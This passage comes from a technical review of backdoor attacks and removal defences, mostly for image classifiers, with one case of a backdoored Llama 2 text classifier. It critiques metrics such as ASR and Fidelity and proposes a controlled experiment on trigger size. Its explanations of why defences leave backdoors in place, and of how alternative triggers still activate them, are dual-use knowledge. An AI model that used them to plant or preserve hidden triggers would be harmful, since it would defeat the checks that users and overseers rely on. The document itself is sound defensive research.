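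Yu found a correlation of -0.98 between the gap and the share of predictions that changed, and describes the gap as a reliable predictor. But a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. As the example shows, the gap is the target's lead after the projection, so its sign determines whether the prediction for any single image changes. The formula shows how a defence can remove a large part of the trigger's effect without changing ASR, but it doesn't explain why SIG left a much larger lead than BadNets.

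LEACE, a more refined method, had the same problem and left an average ASR of 99.2%. It makes the smallest change to the features that removes a concept, here the difference between triggered and clean images. Yu attributes the result to the overlap between the directions of the trigger and the target class. Removing a little along the trigger's direction doesn't change the network's prediction, while removing a lot would also stop the network from recognising real aeroplanes.

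The three attacks that survived projection all alter the whole image, but this doesn't establish that larger triggers leave more of the backdoor behind, because the three also differ from the patch in type and Yu tested the patch at only one size. Trigger area also can't explain why ASR ranged from 68% to 94% among the three, since each affects the whole image.

### Other patterns that produce the attacker's label

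*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the paper in which fine-tuning on alternative triggers failed to disable them, also examines what happens after other defences. It starts from the average shift that the trigger causes in a network's features. To check that this shift was enough to activate the backdoor, the researchers gradually added it to the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% with none of the shift to about 90% at 60% of the shift and almost 100% at the full shift.

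Any pattern that moves the features the same way should therefore activate the backdoor, whatever it looks like. For each image, the researchers searched for small pixel changes that made the network predict the attacker's label and moved the features in the same direction as the trigger does. They did this on networks repaired with neural attention distillation (NAD) and BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons with adversarial noise.

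| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Alternative triggers also often still worked after fine-tuning on correctly labelled inputs that contained the real trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* concludes that defences tend to remove the trigger and leave the backdoor in place.

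These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because small changes tailored to a single image can fool most ordinary networks, with or without a backdoor. In the unrepaired BadNets network, a standard adversarial search given only the target class produced the attacker's label for 98% of images. The researchers checked that clean networks ignored the original triggers, but report no results for the same search on a clean network. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the 63% to 88% comes from a residual backdoor.

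According to the paper, its patterns must use the backdoor because they follow the trigger's direction. But Yu found that in similar networks this direction is nearly the same as the target class's own. If the same is true here, almost any change that makes the network more likely to classify a frog as an aeroplane will also follow the trigger's direction.

Zhu and colleagues ran a related test that answers part of this objection. It also keeps the weights fixed and looks for small changes to the image, but it favours changes that work on the repaired network and not on a clean one. After the five existing defences, these changes produced the attacker's label for an average of 31% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 11% to 27% for the original triggers. After unlearning with the real trigger, the average was 1.5%. So some of the backdoor probably did survive the existing defences.

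The BadNets patch in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* was always 3x3 pixels. Alternative triggers worked more often on networks with the whole-image Blend backdoor than on those with the patch, by about 7 percentage points after BAN and 16 after NAD. This again compares two kinds of trigger rather than two sizes of the same trigger, and the lack of a test on clean networks makes the result even harder to interpret.

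### A trigger that produces a different wrong label

ASR also falls when gradient ascent causes trigger shifting, the side effect that Zhao and colleagues set out to prevent. For example, a model that classified a triggered frog as an "aeroplane" may now classify it as a "bird", which is still wrong.

The gradient formula from Chapagain and colleagues shows how this happens. The target class's score falls in proportion to 1 - p, and every other class's score rises in proportion to that class's own probability. Suppose a triggered frog gets probabilities of 0.90 for "aeroplane", 0.08 for "bird" and 0.02 for "frog". If a step of size 1 acted directly on the scores, "aeroplane" would fall by 0.10, "bird" would rise by 0.08 and "frog" would rise by 0.02. The gap between "bird" and "frog", which already favours "bird", therefore grows with every step.

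If "frog" had come second, the same process would have led to the right answer. Shifting is therefore a problem when the same wrong class comes second for many different images. Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining classes as competing for the trigger until one wins.

To detect a shift, they add the trigger to texts from every class, including the attacker's, and measure how many the network classifies correctly. They compare this accuracy with that of a network retrained without the poisoned texts, because a trigger can make a text harder to classify even for a clean network.

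Chapagain and colleagues used the same approach, and one of their results shows what ASR can miss. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They compared their own method with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent.

| Measure | NPO | Their method | Retrained network |
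|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered texts that flip to the attacker's class | 6.0% | 20.0% | |
| Accuracy on all triggered texts | 66.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% |

NPO did much better on the first measure, which is equivalent to ASR, but on the second it was 12 points worse than the retrained network, while the paper's own method matched that network. NPO classified 94% of triggered texts from the non-target class correctly. If half of the reviews belong to each class, its overall accuracy of 66.9% means that it classified only about 40% of the target-class texts correctly. The trigger had mostly stopped causing texts to be misclassified into the target class, but it now caused texts that belonged in that class to be misclassified. By the same calculation, the paper's own method classified about 79% of the target-class texts correctly.

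This is an unusually clear case. NPO's accuracy on triggered texts had a standard deviation of 13.9 points over three runs, so the shift was probably severe in some runs and mild in others. In 41 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the strongest rival method came within five points of the retrained network. That count covers only the strongest rival in each combination, and plain gradient ascent may shift triggers more often.

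There is less evidence about images. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that gradient ascent with the real trigger could suppress even BadCLIP, an attack on the image-and-text model CLIP that resists many defences. But a low ASR does not show which label the triggered images then received, either here or in BaEraser's results. Shifting does not always happen, though. With most defences in the BackdoorBench comparison, triggered CIFAR-10 images that were no longer assigned to the attacker's class usually got their true label.

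Yu's own defence, InstantForget, lowers ASR without removing the backdoor. It flags images whose features look unusual and, in its main setting, replaces those features with the average for clean images outside the target class. This reduced ASR from 99.5% to 7.1% on average across the four attacks. But all flagged images then have identical features, so the network gives them the same label, whatever they show. The weights don't change, so the backdoor still works if someone switches the defence off.

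Zhu and colleagues propose a definition that would catch this. They call unlearning complete only if the repaired network gives the same outputs as a clean one on both clean and triggered images. This is stricter than requiring a low ASR, but it still concerns only the network's outputs, not its weights.

Neither study of trigger shifting isolates the effect of size, because the text triggers differed in kind as well as in length. No study has tested whether a larger image trigger is more likely to shift. It might be if it hides more of the picture or overrides more of the network's response to the picture, because the true class would then be less likely to rank second among the network's predictions.

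### Separating what remains from what is easy to learn

To show that larger triggers leave more behind, the retraining test would also need to be run on a clean network at each trigger size. Cinà and colleagues found that simple classifiers can learn larger triggers faster, so a few poisoned images might also teach a larger trigger more effectively to a network that has never had a backdoor. These invented figures show how the comparison could change the conclusion, assuming that the defence had first reduced ASR to the same low level for both triggers.

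| Trigger | ASR in the repaired network after retraining | ASR in a clean network after the same training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 7x7 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

The larger trigger's backdoor comes back more strongly, but more of its return is due to how easy the trigger is to learn. By this measure, the smaller trigger left the larger residual backdoor.

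## How should the effect of trigger size be compared across defences?

To isolate the effect of trigger size, an experiment would have to change only the trigger's area, repeat the training many times, and compare how much accuracy each defence loses in reaching the same attack success rate (ASR). None of the papers discussed here does all of this. Pang and colleagues come closest, testing several defences on 3x3 and 6x6 triggers, each at transparencies of 0 and 0.8, which separates size from transparency. At a fixed transparency, NEO, which covers parts of an image to see whether the model's answer changes, caught more triggered images when the trigger was larger. STRIP, which blends each image with a clean one and checks whether the answer stays the same, depended less on size and did worse with larger triggers. But two sizes are too few to show where an effect begins or levels off, and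 the comparison did not include unlearning.

Combining results from different papers would not fill the gap. Two recent papers report results for fine-pruning on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a BadNets backdoor and a poisoning rate of 10%. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) reports a remaining ASR of 4.04%, while *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports 100%. The trigger was a 3x3 patch in the first paper and a picture of a sunflower in the second, but the experiments also differed in how the models were trained and how much clean data the defence was given.

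The amount of clean data can by itself affect how well a defence removes a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tested their own defence with clean sets equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set's size. The BadNets ASR after removal rose from 3.5% to 10.9% and then 14.2%, while clean accuracy improved by one point. If two papers used different amounts of clean data, the resulting difference in ASR could easily be mistaken for an effect of the trigger.

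### Changing only the area

The first series of models should use an opaque square trigger on CIFAR-10, with sides of 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16 and 23 pixels. Each square has about twice the area of the one before, and their areas range from 0.9% to 52% of the image. Liu and colleagues tested triggers only up to 4.8%, well below the sizes at which some detectors and image-cleaning methods fail.

The experiment should include both white squares and squares of random colours, and report their results separately. Enlarging a white square only adds more white, while enlarging a coloured one also adds new detail. ShrinkPad did better against larger white triggers and worse against larger coloured ones.

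Position is harder to hold fixed as the trigger grows, because a 16x16 square anchored in a corner of the picture reaches the centre, where the object usually is. Liu and colleagues used random positions, which avoids favouring one place but makes the backdoor harder to learn. A fixed corner is simpler, and a smaller second run with centred triggers would show whether the results depend on position.

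The poisoning rate should be the same at every trigger size and high enough for the smallest trigger to work reliably. The way poisoned images enter training must also stay the same, because it affects how often the attack succeeds. When Pang and colleagues put poisoned images into every batch, BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time. It succeeded 59.3% of the time when they mixed the images into the dataset at random, and 21.6% of the time when they gave the images a separate, small term in the loss.

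A larger opaque trigger also changes the image more in total, so a second series should keep the total change fixed by making larger triggers fainter. Two reasonable ways to do this are to keep the sum of the mask values at 9, the value for an opaque 3x3 square, or to keep the mask's length (the square root of the sum of the squared values) at 3.

| Trigger | Mask value, same sum | Mask value, same length |
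|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5x5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 7x7 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 16x16 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Keeping the same length is more useful here. In the linear model, the speed of unlearning a known trigger depends only on this length, so the model predicts that size has no effect in this series. Any remaining effect would have to come from something else, such as the number of neurons involved. Keeping the same length is also more practical, because most attacks weaken sharply when the mask value falls below 0.4. The 7x7 trigger stays just above that level with the same length but falls far below it with the same sum. Even with the same length, the series can't go much beyond 7x7.

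### Matching the backdoors before removal

If a 3x3 trigger works 90% of the time before removal and a 7x7 trigger works 99% of the time, a difference in their success after removal may only reflect that initial gap. The experiment should compare models with the same attack success rate (ASR) before removal. Pang and colleagues also measure trojan misclassification confidence, the average probability that the model gives the attacker's class when the attack succeeds. When two attacks have the same ASR, they regard the one with the higher confidence as stronger.

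A model that gives the attacker's class a probability p of 99% looks much like one that gives it 99.99%, but their log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), are 4.6 and 9.2. The difference matters for gradient ascent, because its first steps are proportional to 1 - p and would be 100 times smaller for the second model. Researchers should therefore match models on log-odds as well as ASR. They could do this by saving copies of each model late in training and choosing copies with similar log-odds, ASR and clean accuracy.

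If larger triggers are harder to remove because they make the model more confident, comparing only equally confident models would hide the effect. Researchers should therefore report results both with and without matching. The unmatched comparison shows whether defenders should worry more about larger triggers, and the matched one shows whether size matters apart from the strength of the backdoor.

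### Known, recovered and blind removal

The experiment should test gradient ascent and training with the true labels separately on each model, running each method once with the real trigger and once with a recovered one. If gradient ascent works better on larger triggers and training with the true labels does not, even when both use the real trigger, that would support Liu and colleagues' account of BaEraser. If the difference appears only with recovered triggers, the cause is more likely to be trigger recovery. The experiment should also include fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) to test blind removal, which the linear model does not predict larger triggers would survive better than smaller ones. All these methods should get the same clean images.

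Researchers should also record how well each recovered trigger matches the real one. Pang and colleagues use the mask Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pixels in both triggers divided by the number in at least one. For 3x3 triggers, Neural Cleanse averaged 0.55 against BadNets and 0.13 against IMC. A search that finds only nine of a 7x7 trigger's 49 pixels, as in the earlier example, would score 0.18.

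Default settings can also limit the size of the trigger that a method looks for. For example, TrojanZoo's implementation of ABS, a detector that searches for neurons with an abnormally strong effect on one class, has a default "max trojan size" of 16. With such a limit, a poor result on larger triggers may reflect the setting more than the backdoor.

### Clean models as a control

Xu and colleagues' "twins" showed that a defence can lower accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. Pang and colleagues also ran several defences on clean CIFAR-10 models. Adversarial retraining, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, lowered the accuracy of clean models by 11.1 points and that of backdoored models by 10.4 to 11.4 points, depending on the attack. The loss of accuracy from this defence is therefore almost independent of the backdoor. The clean networks in *Selective Amnesia*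 also lost about one point on average.

For each training seed (the random number that sets the initial weights and the order of the images), the experiment should include a clean model and apply each defence to it. Subtracting the clean model's loss of accuracy from the backdoored model's gives the loss due to the backdoor. For defences that train on triggered images, the clean model needs a separate run at each trigger size. Training on half-covered images could damage any model, and without this control the damage could be mistaken for an effect of removing a backdoor with a larger trigger.

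### When the trigger covers the object

The experiment should also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true labels, which Yang and colleagues call trigger accuracy. With a 3x3 trigger, a fully repaired model can be almost as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones. A 16x16 trigger covers a quarter of the picture, so even a model that never had a backdoor will make more mistakes.

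A harmless patch with the same size and position as the trigger can separate the two causes. If the trigger is white, the patch could be grey. These invented figures show how this control could change the conclusion.

| Trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Accuracy with a harmless patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 88% | 91% | 3 points |
| 16x16 | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

Accuracy on triggered images is 18 points lower for the larger trigger, but nearly all of that difference is because the patch hides the object. The part specific to the trigger is slightly smaller.

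Researchers should first check that the harmless patch rarely produces the attacker's label in the unrepaired model, because a backdoored model can respond to patterns other than its trigger. ASR also needs a baseline from a clean model. A trigger that covers half of each picture may make a clean model predict "aeroplane" more often, which would raise the ASR for large triggers without any backdoor.

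### What common scores hide

Pang and colleagues report the accuracy cost under the name "clean accuracy drop". They use the same name for the accuracy lost when the attacker plants the backdoor, so readers have to check which one a table shows. For the backdoor itself, they report

attack rate deduction = ASR before removal - ASR after removal

Attack rate deduction is a poor measure for comparing trigger sizes because it depends on how well the trigger worked before the defence. In the federated-learning test of FLIP, the deduction was 1.3 points for the smallest trigger, which barely worked even before the defence, and 94.0 points for the next smallest. FLIP left almost no working backdoor in either case.

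Fidelity, the score from *Selective Amnesia*, is (accuracy after repair - ASR after repair) / accuracy before repair. A score of 1 (100%) means the repaired model has kept all its accuracy and the trigger never works. The score can exceed 1 if the repair improves accuracy, and it falls below 0 if ASR is higher than accuracy. *Selective Amnesia* reports one fine-pruning result of 100.97% and lists two Neural Cleanse results only as "< 0%", which does not show how badly the defence failed.

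Liu and colleagues' results for the IMC attack on CIFAR-10 show the uses and limits of Fidelity. NAD's Fidelity with the 3x3 trigger is (70.04 - 42.77)/84.30, or 0.32. The last row of the table shows BaEraser with its penalty reduced almost to zero.

| Defence | Trigger | Clean accuracy after | ASR after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 3x3 | 70.04% | 42.77% | 0.32 |
| NAD | 7x7 | 70.16% | 51.22% | 0.22 |
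| BaEraser | 3x3 | 71.92% | 12.55% | 0.70 |
| BaEraser | 7x7 | 72.52% | 8.81% | 0.76 |
| BaEraser, weak penalty | 3x3 | 64.56% | 1.03% | 0.75 |

As the trigger grew, NAD's Fidelity fell and BaEraser's rose, as Liu and colleagues claimed. But NAD's accuracy hardly changed, and its Fidelity fell because ASR rose, which the score alone doesn't show. Fidelity also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. BaEraser's Fidelity is about the same on the 7x7 trigger at its default setting as on the 3x3 trigger with a weak penalty, even though the model is eight points less accurate in the second case. Weakening the penalty raised Fidelity almost as much as enlarging the trigger did.

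Other combined scores use different scales. Iwahana and colleagues report the defense efficacy rate. Their printed formula has the accuracy and ASR terms the wrong way round, but their results match this version:

defense efficacy rate = (1 + fall in ASR - fall in accuracy) / 2

Both falls are fractions, and the formula counts a rise as zero. A defence that does nothing therefore scores 0.5. On the same IMC figures, NAD's score falls from 0.71 to 0.67 and BaEraser's rises from 0.88 to 0.90. These changes are less than half as large as those in Fidelity, so an effect of trigger size measured with one score can't be compared directly with one measured with the other.

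### Comparing accuracy at the same ASR

Researchers could make a better comparison by running each defence at several settings and plotting clean accuracy against the remaining ASR. They would vary the penalty for BaEraser, the share of neurons deleted for fine-pruning, and the learning rate or number of passes for fine-tuning. They could then read off how much clean accuracy each defence loses at a chosen ASR, such as 10%, for every trigger size.

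If no setting gives an ASR of exactly 10%, researchers can interpolate linearly between the nearest two. Against the 3x3 IMC trigger, one BaEraser setting left an ASR of 9.29% and cost 16.17 points of accuracy, and the next left 11.52% and cost 12.41 points. Interpolating between them gives a loss of about 15 points at an ASR of 10%. If a defence never reaches 10%, researchers should report that instead of extrapolating.

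A single setting can also suit one trigger size better than another. Yang and colleagues' defence trains a network to score the attacker's class at least a fixed margin below the best alternative on every clean image from another class. The trigger then has to raise that class's score by more than the margin to change the network's answer. In a deliberately weak version of the defence, with few clean images and a low learning rate, increasing the margin from 1 to 10 reduced ASR from 69.6% to 4.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 96%. If a larger trigger raised the score of the attacker's class further, a margin chosen for a 3x3 trigger could fail against a 7x7 one, even though a wider margin would have stopped both with little loss of accuracy.

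Accuracy can also vary widely while ASR stays low. When Yang and colleagues varied how heavily the full method weighted this part of the training, ASR never exceeded 0.4%, but accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 94.4%. A paper that reported only one of these settings could make the same defence appear to reduce accuracy substantially or hardly at all.

Pang and colleagues summarise a similar curve for attacks by the area under it, after rescaling each attack's lowest and highest values to 0 and 1. Rescaling works for comparing the shapes of curves, but here it would remove the difference in accuracy loss that the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers should keep the original units and compare sizes at several values of ASR, since the curves for two sizes may cross.

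### How many models the experiment needs

Suppose a repaired CIFAR-10 model has an ASR of 5% on the 9,000 test images from outside the target class. The error from having a limited number of images is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 9,000) = 0.0023

or about 0.2 percentage points. This describes how precisely the test measures one particular model. It says nothing about how different the result would be if the researchers trained the model again, and that variation is often much larger. The earlier estimate for BaEraser was 2.4 points, about ten times the sampling error. Pang and colleagues trained ten models for each attack and found that the fall in ASR from fine-pruning had a standard deviation of 1.8 points for BadNets and 9.3 for Adversarial Backdoor Embedding.

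Testing more images would therefore help very little compared with training more models. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, an experiment would need about 23 models at each of two trigger sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. With a standard deviation of 9.3 points, it would need about 340 per size.

### Estimating the effect of size

Using all the sizes together is more efficient than comparing the smallest with the largest. For each defence d, researchers can fit a line:

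ASR after removal = a_d + b_d × log₂(area) + random error

The slope b_d is the change in ASR each time the trigger's area doubles. The same method works for the accuracy lost at a fixed ASR. That loss is the better main outcome because ASR can change little once it is near zero.

For IMC on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' three trigger sizes give a slope of +3.5 points per doubling for NAD and -1.5 for BaEraser. Their claim is about the difference between the defences, which is 5.0 points per doubling, so researchers have to test that difference directly. Showing that one slope is statistically significant and the other is not is insufficient, because two nearly equal slopes can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

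Whether 5.0 points is convincing depends on the variation between runs, which Liu and colleagues did not report. If single runs of both defences had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference would be almost six times its standard error. If NAD's standard deviation were 10 points instead, the difference would be only 1.9 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of two. This example is also one of the most favourable in their tables, so it can't represent all 12 combinations of attack and dataset.

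With the same number of models at each size, testing seven sizes from 3x3 to 23x23 would reduce the standard error of each slope to about a third of its value with Liu and colleagues' three sizes. But a straight line would be misleading if a defence improved up to a certain size and then failed, as could happen with methods that ignore regions larger than a quarter of the image. Researchers should plot the results before fitting a line, and fit separate slopes if the direction changes.

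Researchers should also run every defence on the same backdoored models. For each seed, they can then subtract one defence's slope from the other's, which cancels out much of the variation between models. Suppose ten seeds give an average difference of 5 points per doubling of trigger size, with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√10, or about 1.3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 7.9 points, which excludes zero but leaves the exact size of the difference uncertain.

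### Which controls researchers already use

The table compares four of the papers on the main controls.

| Paper | Trigger sizes in defence tests | Repeated training | Clean model put through the defence | Several settings of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 3x3 and 6x6 | Ten models, with spread | Yes | Defaults in the main tests |
| Liu and colleagues | 3x3, 5x5 and 7x7 | Five trials, no spread | No | Yes, for BaEraser at 3x3 |
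| Iwahana and colleagues | One trigger for each attack | No spread in the tables | For detection only | Yes, for their own method |
| Yang and colleagues | One size for each dataset | No spread in the tables | Not in the main tests | Yes, for their own method |

Yang and colleagues used patches of 3x3, 6x6 and 32x32 pixels, but they put the larger patches on larger images, so the patches covered only 0.9%, 0.9% and 2.0% of the image. Their main tables also leave out trigger accuracy, although they name it as one of their measures.

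Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting for BackdoorBench. They varied the poisoning ratio, the dataset and the network, but they list trigger size as something analysed in TrojanZoo rather than in BackdoorBench.

For one attack, dataset and pattern, the experiment described here would need at most 4,800 repairs, less than half the number of evaluations in BackdoorBench. Ten seeds at seven trigger sizes make 70 backdoored models. There are seven ways to repair each one: gradient ascent and training with true labels, each with a real and a recovered trigger, plus the three blind methods. At six settings each, that is 2,940 repairs. The clean models would add at most 1,860.
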